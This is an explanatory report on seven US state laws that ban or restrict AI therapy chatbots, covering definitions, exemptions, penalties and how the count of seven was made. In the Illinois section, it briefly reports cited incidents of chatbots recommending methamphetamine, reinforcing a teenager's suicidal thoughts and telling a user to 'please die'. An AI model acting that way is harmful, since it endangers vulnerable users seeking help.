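# Seven US state laws that ban or restrict AI therapy chatbots

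## What the seven laws cover and how the count was made

By December 2026, seven US states had enacted laws that ban or restrict AI therapy chatbots. These are conversational AI systems that companies offer or people use for mental health treatment or counseling. Nevada and Illinois passed their laws in the summer of 2025. Tennessee, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island followed between April and June 2026.

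The seven laws set different kinds of rules, though news reports tend to call them all bans. Illinois, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island prohibit anyone from providing therapy to the public through AI, whatever the product is called, unless a qualified professional provides it. Tennessee prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as a mental health professional but does not regulate the conversations themselves. Colorado limits what companies may claim and also sets rules for therapists who use AI. Nevada restricts both how companies program AI systems and how they describe them.

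Most of the seven laws also apply to licensed professionals, such as psychologists, counsellors and social workers. These professionals may generally use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, including scheduling, billing and note-taking. The laws place duties on companies and professionals, not users, so a person who tells ChatGPT about a panic attack does not break any of these laws.

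| State | Enacted | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | June 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Limits on how companies program and describe AI systems |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Ban on offering therapy |
| Tennessee | 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Ban on claims |
| Maine | 13 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | Ban on offering therapy |
| Colorado | 3 June 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Supervised use by therapists; limits on company claims |
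| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 | Ban on offering therapy |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Ban on offering therapy |

The 2026 dates come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), in the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* gives the date the Illinois law was signed. As of December 2026, six of the seven laws are in effect, all except Rhode Island's.

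### Licensing and consumer protection

The laws draw on two powers that states held long before chatbots, one of which is the licensing of professions. States, rather than the federal government, mostly decide who may practise psychology, counselling or social work. A licensing statute can allow only licence holders to do certain work, such as diagnosing or treating mental disorders. It can also restrict the professional use of a title, such as "psychologist", to licence holders. Someone who does the reserved work or uses the reserved title without a licence or an exemption engages in unlicensed practice. Many states exempt clergy and supervised students, for example. A licensing board or a court can order an unlicensed practitioner to stop, and many states add fines or criminal charges.

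Software fits this licensing scheme awkwardly because a chatbot cannot sit an examination and has no licence for a board to take away. Statutes written for people also left it unclear whether a company practises counselling when its program answers a distressed user. The new laws settle that question, at least in part. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the bans rest largely on the states' authority to license mental health professionals. *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, groups them with other AI licensing laws, including those for nursing and legal services, in which legislators have to decide which professional tasks a machine may do at all.

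The other power is consumer protection. State laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general usually enforces them. If a company tells customers that its chatbot is a licensed therapist, the attorney general has to show only that the claim misleads people, not that the chatbot's replies amounted to psychotherapy. Patty Lewis, a Missouri state representative who sponsored a ban on such claims, told a committee in March 2026 that "a person cannot falsely advertise that they are a licensed mental health professional" (KCUR, 2026), and she wanted the same logic applied to AI.

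Several of the seven legislatures used both powers. The purpose clause of the Illinois act, which the law firm HeplerBroom reproduces in *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, begins with the delivery of therapy by licensed or otherwise qualified people, then adds an aim to "protect consumers from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Tennessee sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and gives injured people a private right of action, so they can sue as well as the state. In *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*, a statement from the Colorado Senate Democrats, the Colorado sponsors cited both the quality of human care and a worry that people mistake chatbots for legitimate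 therapy.

Consumer protection law also applies where no AI therapy law exists. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that more than 20 attorneys general, from both parties, opposed a move by the Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 to displace state laws relating to AI. They said in their comments that they would scrutinise companies' use of AI under their consumer protection and privacy statutes. A company that passes off a chatbot as a therapist therefore still runs a legal risk in states outside the seven. The seven laws add specific rules, and in the states that ban offering AI therapy, labelling the chatbot honestly is not enough to comply.

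### Four kinds of product

People discuss their mental health with products of quite different sorts, and the laws do not reach them all equally.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, answers questions on any subject. Its maker does not sell it as a mental health product, but users still bring their troubles to it. A companion chatbot is designed to keep up a continuing personal or emotional relationship with its user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states that had enacted laws on companion chatbots through the first half of 2026. Risks to minors were a leading concern.

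Wellness and therapy apps are the most obvious products these laws address. Their makers sell them for stress, low mood or anxiety, and some promise general well-being while others promise something close to treatment, so legislators have had to distinguish between the two. The Colorado General Assembly, for example, considered an amendment to its bill that defined "therapeutic communication", the term these laws use for exchanges with a client that are meant to diagnose, treat or support. The definition included emotional support, reassurance or empathy in response to distress, as well as work on treatment plans and behavioural feedback. It excluded general wellness education and guidance, provided that the purpose was overall health and not a specific mental, emotional or behavioural concern. A breathing exercise offered to everyone would therefore be excluded, but the same exercise offered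 in reply to a user who describes panic attacks could be covered.

A digital therapeutic is software intended to treat a health condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a medical device, depending largely on its intended use. Claiming that software treats depression can trigger FDA review, which a company may avoid by selling much the same exercises for relaxation. Some digital therapeutics deliver fixed lessons rather than conversation, so a rule about chatbots may not cover them.

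Companion chatbots and therapy chatbots can be hard to separate. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (CalMatters, 2026) describes a companion-like chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening" and responds to messages of anxiety and sadness with reassurance. Whether a ban on presenting a chatbot as a therapist covers this character would depend on its name and self-description, while a ban on offering therapy would depend on what the character does and who offers it. Under the second kind of ban, renaming it "Good Listener" would not necessarily help the company.

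### Where the figure of seven comes from

The count of seven goes back to the 2026 mid-year report on state AI legislation by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that follows state AI bills. Becker's Behavioral Health cited that report when it wrote that five states had enacted laws restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada. On 10 November 2026, a sister publication, Becker's Hospital Review, published a list by Ruder (2026), *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. It has the same states in the same order, with the five from 2026 listed alphabetically before Illinois and Nevada, so the Coalition's report is the likely source of both.

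The wording grew stronger, from states that "restrict" the chatbots in the earlier headline to states that "ban" them in the later one. DHInsights quotes the Coalition describing Tennessee's law as a rule about a system that "advertises or represents to the public" that it can act as a mental health professional. By that description, the law bans claims about what a chatbot can do, which is not clear from the November headline.

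Other counts differ. They include MultiState's map from April 2026, The Professions Cloud's guide for therapists, *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026), and a survey by Moen (2026) published by the maker of a mental health app, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*. Becker's Behavioral Health also published a second list, *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. The table compares each with the seven.

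| Count | Date | States added | States left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | April 2026 | Idaho, Utah | Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Becker's Behavioral Health, six-state list | Mid-2026 | New York, Utah | Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| The Professions Cloud | 13 October 2026 | Utah | Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Moen | 25 October 2026 | Utah | Colorado, Maine |

Timing explains some of this, because MultiState drew its map in the week when Tennessee and Idaho acted, before the other four legislatures of 2026 had finished. Moen's omissions are probably due to his method. He listed only statutes he could read on a legislature's own site or in official session-law text, and left out laws he had only seen mentioned elsewhere. His count is therefore useful for checking the states it includes, but it doesn't reliably show whether Colorado and Maine have such laws.

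Counts differ on Utah because of what its law does. The 2025 law lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they tell users that the chatbot is not human, among other conditions, so it belongs in a count of laws about AI and mental health but not in a count of bans. In *States crack down on AI therapy*, Pluribus News, which covers state legislatures, reported three new laws in 2025 but used the word "bans" only for Illinois and Nevada.

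Idaho and Nebraska are harder to exclude from the count. MultiState reported that Idaho's law, like Tennessee's, prohibits chatbots from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Nebraska's LB 525 combines a farm data privacy act with a Conversational AI Safety Act. According to the technology firm Enterprise DNA, the latter bars chatbots from claiming to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. Both provisions look like bans on claims, but in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) class both acts as companion chatbot laws that take effect in 2027. They also identify misrepresentation of licensed professional services as a theme common to all twelve laws they reviewed.

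The list of seven does not follow from a consistent test of what a law forbids. If the test is whether a company may offer AI therapy without a professional, only Illinois, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island clearly qualify. If a ban on claims is enough, as it must be for Tennessee to qualify, there is a good case for including Idaho and Nebraska, and there may be one for other states with companion chatbot laws. The best defence of the list is that each of the seven legislatures passed a law specifically about mental health care, while Nebraska, for one, put its clause into a general chatbot act. That is a reasonable way to draw up a list, but a poor basis for saying that therapy chatbots are illegal in exactly seven states.

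The therapy laws in Colorado and Rhode Island can be confused with those states' companion chatbot laws, both of which start in 2027 according to Tobey and colleagues. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) also lists a total of seven states, but its count covers states that put requirements on consumer-facing chatbots in 2026. These cannot be the same seven, since Illinois and Nevada enacted their therapy laws in 2025.

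### Missouri and the laws passed since

Missouri nearly became the eighth state, and some trackers wrote as though it had. Under the House text of its bill, anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state "shall not advertise or represent to the public" that it can act as a mental health professional or provide therapy or a diagnosis. A violation would have counted as an unlawful practice under the state's consumer protection statute, the Merchandising Practices Act. A House committee approved the measure 14 to 0, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' official summary of *HCS HBs 2368 & 2318*.

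The separate bills went no further, but Missouri legislators also wrote the clause into versions of two large health care bills, as section 407.3007. It appears in the House committee's version of *Senate Bill No. 1019* and in a Senate version of House Bill 2372.

Engine, a policy group for technology start-ups, reported in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that SB 1019 included a ban on AI therapy chatbots and had gone to the governor. The legal tracker ungovr, in *Missouri* (2026), said the ban was in HB 2372 instead and expected it to take effect on 28 August.

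The final texts contradict both. The Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1019* (2026), in the form that both chambers passed, has five sections, none of which mentions AI. They let certain public hospitals invest up to half of their available funds, adjust what hospitals and hospital districts may do outside their boundaries, and require health care providers to report Lyme disease within three days. The final version of the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2372* (2026) no longer includes section 407.3007. Its list of eighty new sections goes directly from 383.155 to 579.060.

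Governor Mike Kehoe signed the two bills along with four others, according to the Missouri Governor's Office announcement *Governor Kehoe Signs Healthcare Legislation into Law*. *Missouri governor signs wide-ranging bipartisan healthcare bill into law* (Quinn and Spoerre, 2026) dates the signing to 13 July 2026. SB 1019 is therefore law, but it does not concern chatbots. Because ungovr knew of no other AI provision that had cleared the 2026 session, Missouri appears to have no AI therapy law, and its attorney general would have to proceed under the general Merchandising Practices Act.

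New York enacted the most prominent state chatbot law since the summer. In late October 2026, it adopted wider restrictions on how companion chatbots may behave with children, the Associated Press reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Despite the word "ban" in the headline, New York does not count as an eighth state, because the law regulates companion chatbots and does not reserve therapy for professionals.

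## Illinois: therapy only from a licensed professional

Illinois enacted the first of the four bans on offering therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054, originally House Bill 1806). Under its main rule, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to people in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The rule mentions AI only as one way of offering therapy, in the phrase "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence". Without that phrase, the rule would still cover a company whose chatbot treats people, because no licensed professional conducts the treatment.

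The rule therefore applies to people as well as software, as DLA Piper pointed out in *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025). The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL, 2025), which initiated the bill, explained to its members that someone who avoids protected titles such as "social worker" or "counselor" still needs a licence to offer these services, and that a therapist who loses a licence cannot carry on under another title.

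### What counts as therapy, and who may provide it

Under the act, therapy means any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, apart from religious counselling and peer support. The client need not have a disorder, and the method does not matter. The word "improve" makes the definition broad, since the makers of meditation courses and sleep apps also hope to improve their customers' mental health. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, complained to legislators that the word covers many products and services that licensed professionals do not currently provide, and added that the professional associations define therapy more narrowly. ATA Action's members include companies with a commercial interest in the matter, but the criticism is fair given the act's wording.

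The definition covers only services provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health, which suggests that the provider's purpose matters. OpenAI can argue that it offers ChatGPT to answer questions on any subject, even though some users confide in it. A company that sells an app for anxiety cannot easily make that argument.

The list of licensed professionals includes clinical psychologists, social workers, professional counsellors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists, psychiatric nurses with advanced training and some addiction counsellors. It also covers anyone else whom Illinois authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician".

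That exception is odd, because psychiatrists are physicians and many of them provide psychotherapy. The bill as introduced had both physicians and behaviour analysts on the list. The Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *HB1806* (2025), shows that a House committee removed the analysts with one amendment and the physicians with another. Read literally, the act now forbids psychiatrists to offer psychotherapy, and ATA Action asked legislators to clarify that physicians may do so. It seems very unlikely that anyone intended such a ban, especially as NASW-IL thanked the state's medical society for supporting the bill. The committee may have wanted to exempt doctors from the act's limits on AI, which bind only "licensed professionals", and overlooked that the same definition determines who may offer therapy.

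### What therapists may hand over to AI

Licensed professionals who use AI for administrative and supplementary support remain fully responsible for everything the system produces and for how it uses data. For example, a therapist who signs an AI-written note containing an invented symptom cannot shift responsibility to the software company.

| Task | Rule for licensed professionals |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders, billing, insurance claims | Allowed |
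| Drafting messages about logistics | Allowed, without therapeutic advice |
| Preparing records and therapy notes | Allowed, with written consent for recorded or transcribed sessions |
| Analysing anonymised data on clients' progress | Allowed, subject to the professional's review |
| Finding referrals and outside resources | Allowed |
| Generating recommendations or treatment plans | Only with the professional's review and approval |
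| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Forbidden |
| Therapeutic communication with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The consent rule applies when a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and someone records or transcribes the session. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must then consent in writing, on paper or electronically, and may later withdraw consent. A client does not give consent by accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other matters, by closing a pop-up window, or by agreeing because the therapist deceived them.

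The act requires disclosure and consent only when a session is recorded or transcribed, so a clinic can use AI for billing without either. *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a blog post about the act, suggests that therapists may have to disclose even the search function in their email, but the act's text does not support that.

AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not conduct therapeutic communication with a client, even with review. The act's examples of such communication include reflecting a client's feelings back and offering reassurance to someone in distress. A psychologist who gives clients a chatbot to practise with between sessions would probably break the rule, even if the psychologist read every transcript. The one possible defence is that the act covers only communication "in a clinical or professional setting", which a client's home arguably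 is not. But if a therapist supplies the chatbot as part of treatment, the setting seems professional wherever the client uses it.

The House committee added the ban on detecting emotions to the original bill, with no exception for consent or review. The ban is hard to reconcile with the permission to use AI for notes. Software can write down that a client said "I feel hopeless," but noting that the client sounded depressed would count as detecting a mental state. The ban probably also covers software that searches transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking, even if it only alerts the therapist.

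*An Illinois AI therapy ban* raises a related problem with automated moderation. A mental health professional who runs an online community might use a filter that infers what the writer of a message intends, which could count as detecting a mental state. The act uses the Illinois Human Rights Act's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The post takes this to include even simple if-then rules. That is probably too broad, since a fixed rule does not obviously "infer" anything, but an ordinary machine-learning filter would meet the definition.

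A separate clause makes therapists' records, and their communications with people seeking therapy, confidential under the state's existing mental health confidentiality law. It does not mention the conversation logs that a chatbot company keeps when no licensed professional is involved.

### Exemptions, and apps that avoid the word therapy

One stated purpose of the act is to respect "individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based mental health support", so it exempts religious counselling and peer support. It also exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services".

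Religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders acting within their religious duties. It must be explicitly faith-based, and they may not present it as clinical care. Peer support must come from people with lived experience of a mental health condition or of recovery from substance use. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* concludes that chatbots for spiritual support remain legal and that language models may still write the informal advice found in online health communities. The definitions make both conclusions doubtful, because a chatbot is not a religious leader and has no such lived experience. Human volunteers have a better claim to the exemption. The post gives the example of 7 Cups, which matches people who want support with trained volunteers. Even their claim is not certain, because peer support must take place "without clinical intervention", which the act does not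 define.

App makers therefore have to rely mainly on the exemption for self-help. The exemption depends on what a product purports to offer, while the definition of therapy depends on what the service is for, so the two tests can conflict. For example, an app might call itself a "mood coach", never use the word therapy, and talk a user with panic attacks through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Its maker would say that the app is a self-help resource and does not purport to be therapy. The state could answer that a conversation tailored to one person is a service, not "material". It could also argue that an app offering to relieve panic attacks purports to offer therapy, whatever it calls itself, because the act defines therapy as treating or improving mental health. But nearly all self-help aims to improve mental health, so the second argument would leave almost nothing exempt.

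The bill's backers distinguished general content from personal interaction. Representative Bob Morgan, its chief sponsor, said people in Illinois would keep "many helpful, therapeutic relaxation and calming apps", according to the state licensing department's press release, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). NASW-IL told its members that apps with generalised content, such as meditations and mood trackers, are exempt if they do not simulate a therapeutic relationship. In its view, the law covers apps and chatbots that offer diagnosis, advice or emotional support, as well as a self-described coach that gives therapeutic advice.

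The act does not draw the line there, though it would be a sensible place. The phrase "therapeutic relationship" does not appear in the text. Emotional support appears only as an example of therapeutic communication, a term the act uses to limit licensed professionals, not to define what companies may sell. NASW-IL warned that its summary was not legal advice. A company whose app gives personal replies and avoids the word "therapy" could argue that the act allows it, but could not be sure of winning.

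### Penalties

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses the state's therapists, enforces the act. It may investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The offender has 60 days to pay, and the department's order has the force of a court judgment. Unlike Tennessee's law, the act gives injured users no express right to sue.

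The law also does not explain how to count violations. A company with 10,000 users in Illinois could owe at most $10,000 if offering its app counts as one violation, or up to $100 million if each user counts as a separate violation.

### Who backed the bill and why

Morgan, a Democrat from Deerfield, filed HB 1806 on 27 January 2025. Senator Ram Villivalam, a Democrat from Chicago, led it in the Senate. NASW-IL called the bill its own initiative and thanked the ACLU of Illinois and the medical society for their support. The association chose the short title so that its initials would spell WOPR, the name of the military supercomputer in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the film, the computer nearly starts a nuclear war before concluding that the only way to win is not to play. Kyle Hillman, NASW-IL's director of legislative affairs, applied that line to replacing therapists with AI, but also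 said, "This isn't a ban on AI".

 

When NASW-IL published those remarks in May 2025, no legislator had voted against the bill. Morgan chaired the House Health Care Licenses Committee, which approved the bill 14 to 0. William Hauter, the committee's Republican spokesperson, voted yes (Illinois General Assembly, *House Committee Roll Call*, 2025). The full House passed the bill 105 to 0 on 7 April, and the Senate passed it 56 to 0 on 22 May. On 30 May the House accepted the Senate's changes, mainly to the definition of AI, by 112 to 0 with one member voting present. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 1 August.

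Supporters gave several reasons, and they do not all justify the same rule. One was deception. Aubrey's *Democratic lawmaker grows concerned with use of AI in health care* reported Morgan's statement that the social workers' association was hearing from more and more users of online services who had not known they were talking to chatbots. After the signing, Morgan said that people in crisis had "unknowingly turned to AI for help", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists*. A disclosure requirement or a Tennessee-style ban on claims would address the deception.

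Morgan also told the committee that AI cannot exercise ethical judgement, recognise when a person is in crisis, or adapt to non-verbal cues and emotional tone. If he was right, an honest label is not enough, and his argument supports a ban on AI offering therapy.

Supporters of the act publicly cited mostly anecdotal evidence. IDFPR pointed to a news report in which a therapist chatbot recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. NASW-IL described a chatbot that told a journalist it was acceptable to take methamphetamine before driving a cab, which may be a garbled account of the same exchange. On its campaign page, NASW-IL also cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and Google's Gemini telling a user to "please die". These failures are serious, but the act may well not apply to Gemini, which is a general-purpose chatbot.

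Cost and jobs also came up in the debate. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, Representative Nabeela Syed, a co-sponsor, accused companies of cutting costs by handing complex care to unlicensed or "non-human providers". Experts at a 2024 joint hearing of two House committees had warned regulators against treating AI as a cheaper alternative to expert care. IDFPR said the law would also protect the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. A professional association that proposes a bill reserving work for its members has an obvious interest in the result. Its safety argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want better evidence than anecdotes.

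### The research problem and HB 5003

The act makes such evidence harder to gather in Illinois because it has no exception for research. Suppose a university hospital wants to test a therapy chatbot on patients. If the chatbot treats them on its own, no licensed professional conducts the therapy. If a licensed psychologist runs the study and lets the chatbot talk to participants, the psychologist breaks the rule on therapeutic communication. Ethics board approval and participants' consent don't change either result. The hospital could argue that a closed study is not an offer "to the public", but that argument would not protect the psychologist. Researchers in Illinois would have trouble running a study like Dartmouth College's trial of its therapy chatbot, Therabot.

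On 4 February 2026 Morgan tried to fix this himself by filing HB 5003, which would have exempted "qualified research programs" from the prohibitions until 1 January 2030. According to the bill's findings, research on AI in mental health care could expand access to evidence-based treatment for underserved populations. Hillman had taken a much harder line when the original act became law, calling the idea that AI can fill the shortage of providers "a dangerous myth".

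The exemption was narrow. An academic medical centre had to conduct or supervise the research, and it needed a hospital licence, accreditation and an affiliation with a medical school or university. Neither a psychology department without a hospital partner nor a company working alone would have qualified. An ethics board had to approve the study and review it at least once a year. The researchers had to test the AI system for safety before any participant used it, monitor it in real time for crises and therapeutic errors, and have licensed professionals available to step in. Centres had to register their studies with IDFPR and report each year on participants and serious adverse events. A centre that passed off a commercial service as research would have lost the exemption for that programme and could not have obtained a new one for at least two years.

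One condition would have let researchers use AI systems only as adjuncts to the services of licensed professionals. Researchers could have tested whether a chatbot helps people who already see a therapist, but could not easily have tested whether it helps people who have no therapist. The second question matters most for the underserved populations in the bill's findings.

ATA Action supported the exemption, but in a letter to Morgan's committee on 26 March 2026 it pointed out that patients could use experimental software during a study and would lose access once the FDA had cleared the product. Because the main rule covers therapy by any means, not just by chatbot, a digital therapeutic that treats depression through fixed lessons may also break it if no licensed professional conducts the treatment. According to ATA Action, patients in Illinois already use FDA-cleared digital therapeutics.

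In its letter, ATA Action proposed a general exemption for AI tools that the FDA has approved or cleared. As a second choice, it proposed allowing therapy that a licensed professional has "conducted, ordered or prescribed", and letting professionals use FDA-cleared products to communicate with clients if the products also complied with federal health privacy law. Adding "prescribed" would have changed the act considerably, because a therapist could then have prescribed a cleared chatbot without taking part in the conversations.

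Legislators took up neither amendment. The House sent HB 5003 to a subcommittee on health care AI on 16 March. The full committee cancelled its 27 March hearing, and the bill went back to the Rules Committee that day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026). Bills that miss a committee deadline usually end up there, and no later action on HB 5003 is known. The original act remains in force. HB 5003 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to file a new bill.

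## Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont: three laws with the same basic rule

In 2026 Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont each enacted a version of the Illinois ban on offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a qualified professional provides it. All three bills began with text close to the Illinois act, but legislators rewrote much of it. The laws differ on who counts as a professional, whether a therapist may let a client talk to a chatbot, and what a company risks by breaking the ban.

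| | Maine | Rhode Island | Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | LD 2082, Public Law chapter 687 | S 2197, Public Laws chapter 374 | H.816, Act 156 |
| In force from | 29 July 2026 | 22 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Who may not offer AI therapy | Any person | Any individual, corporation or entity | Any corporation or entity |
| Who may provide therapy | Licensed professionals | Anyone with a state licence, credential or certification for therapy | A long list that includes peer support providers and some unlicensed psychotherapists |
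| AI conversations with a therapist's clients | Forbidden | Apparently allowed with consent, once a treatment relationship exists | Apparently allowed if the professional reviews and approves the services |
| Approved research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Federally authorised products | Some exempt | Exempt if cleared by the FDA | Allowed if a professional prescribes or recommends them |
| Main remedy against a company | Unfair Trade Practices Act | Investigation, with no fine for offering AI therapy | Consumer Protection Act, including private lawsuits |

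The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) became law on 13 April. The Legislature says non-emergency laws from that session took effect on 29 July, so the 14 July date in the law firm Orrick's AI law tracker appears to be a mistake.

Rhode Island's therapy law took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). That date fits the bill's clause that it "shall take effect upon passage". Governor Daniel McKee signed the law that month, along with an act on AI companions and a third bill on AI in health care. Becker's Behavioral Health dated the therapy law from 1 January 2027, but that date belongs to the companion act. All seven state therapy laws are therefore already in effect.

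### Who is bound, and who counts as a professional

The ban in Rhode Island's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) repeats the Illinois sentence almost word for word, including the phrase "Internet-based artificial intelligence". The act also takes its definitions of consent, administrative support, religious counselling and peer support from Illinois with only small changes, such as extending peer support to people who have recovered from gambling problems. Nine Rhode Island representatives also filed a separate bill, H 8242, under the Illinois act's title.

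Rhode Island defines therapy more narrowly than Illinois does. The Illinois definition covers services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, and Rhode Island left out "improve". That word caused much of the uncertainty about meditation and sleep apps in Illinois. Their makers can more easily argue that Rhode Island's law doesn't cover them, since an app can aim to improve sleep or mood without treating anything. The maker of an app that offers to relieve panic attacks would still have trouble making that argument.

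Rhode Island also avoided Illinois's mistake over psychiatrists. Its definition of a professional covers anyone with a valid state licence, credential or certification to provide therapy, and does not exclude physicians.

Maine put its rules for professionals into the separate statute that governs each occupation. Representative Amy Kuhn, the bill's sponsor, told a committee in February that it covered six groups: advanced practice nurses, osteopathic physicians, other physicians, psychologists, social workers, and counselling professionals together with marriage and family therapists. The enacted law adds seven sections to the licensing title of Maine's statutes. The extra section seems to be for alcohol and drug counsellors, and was probably added because of a wrong section number in the draft. Lunner (2026), in *Testimony of Kristina Lunner*, told the committee on behalf of the state's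 licensing department that the draft's section for social workers fell in the chapter on alcohol and drug counsellors. She asked legislators to choose one group or provide for both, and the final law has a section in each chapter.

Vermont's list of mental health professionals is much longer. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes physicians, psychiatric nurses, psychologists, social workers, several kinds of counsellor, psychoanalysts and behaviour analysts. It also covers certified peer support providers, and psychotherapists and psychoanalysts who have no licence or certificate. The list ends with "any other professional who provides mental health services", a circular definition that almost anyone who does the work for a living could claim to meet.

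The Vermont law is therefore hardly a licensing rule. It requires a responsible human being, and other Vermont statutes decide who may practise. A company could staff a counselling service with unlicensed psychotherapists and still comply, although the same service would break the Illinois act. It could not use chatbots instead, because a mental health professional must be "an individual".

The ban also covers fewer providers. It applies to "a corporation or entity", whereas the version that the Vermont House passed applied to "a person, corporation, or other entity". A programmer who sells a therapy chatbot without forming a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover her because legislators deliberately removed "person". A court might still decide that a one-woman business is an entity. The difference matters little for the well-known apps, which are all run by companies.

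A more serious uncertainty is what Vermont counts as mental health services. The law defines them as services to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental or behavioural health "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and the word "and" seems to require both. It defines therapeutic communication broadly, to include reassurance or empathy offered as clinical support to someone in distress. But a therapeutic decision is "the final clinical determination" about a diagnosis or about choosing, changing or ending treatment.

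Suppose a chatbot comforts a user with depression every evening but never gives a diagnosis or recommends a course of treatment. Its maker could argue that the chatbot communicates without deciding anything, so the company provides no mental health services. The attorney general could reply that the chatbot selects a treatment when it picks a breathing exercise over a thought diary, and that this choice is final because no one else reviews it. The reply is persuasive for an app that delivers a structured programme such as cognitive behavioural therapy, but weaker for one that mostly listens.

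### What therapists may do with AI

Maine stayed closest to Illinois on therapists' own use of AI. *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082* (Kuhn, 2026) describes three levels of risk. At the lowest level, professionals may use AI freely for administrative support, such as asking ChatGPT for driving directions from the Maine turnpike to the therapist's office. At the middle level, the client must agree to the use of AI for supplementary support, such as therapy notes. At the highest level, professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates.

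Maine requires therapists to disclose more than Illinois does, but its rule on how clients give consent is looser. A therapist who records or transcribes a session must tell the client how the company will store the session data, whether it will use the data for training, and when it will delete them. Illinois requires therapists to disclose only that they will use AI and for what purpose. Kuhn's amended bill let clients consent aloud, which the hospital system MaineHealth welcomed because many of its patients lack transport, printers or scanners. BillTrack50's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an automated summary, adds that therapists may not refuse care to clients who withhold consent. It describes the consent as written, which conflicts with Kuhn's account.

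One sentence in Kuhn's draft would have undone much of this by allowing licensed people to "provide therapy or psychotherapy services through the use" of AI, provided they kept to their scope of practice and the bill's restrictions. In comments that Lunner passed on, Maine's medical licensing board warned that the wording could confuse people and hamper enforcement. The board proposed limiting the permission to administrative and supplementary support. Legislators seem to have agreed, since the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the enacted permission in the same terms.

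Rhode Island's law differs most from Illinois's on this point. Illinois bars therapists from using AI for any therapeutic communication with clients. Rhode Island forbids it only "without an established relationship" in which the professional has agreed to diagnose and treat the patient and the patient has consented. The wording is hard to follow, but the most natural reading is that a psychologist may give an existing patient a chatbot to practise with between sessions. The relationship need not have begun in person.

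Rhode Island also gives professionals less responsibility than Illinois, where therapists are responsible for everything their AI produces. Rhode Island makes them responsible for clinical judgement and for "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of the patient's use, "but not for vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". If a practice's chatbot told a patient to stop taking medication, the psychologist would have to show reasonable oversight but would not be responsible for the advice itself. The law does not make the vendor responsible either, so an injured patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

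The law probably allows chatbots within an established relationship, because its operative rules make an exception for such relationships. Someone could argue otherwise from the law's definition of "permitted use" of AI as help with administrative or supplementary support, since both are defined to exclude therapeutic communication. But the term "permitted use" never appears in the operative rules.

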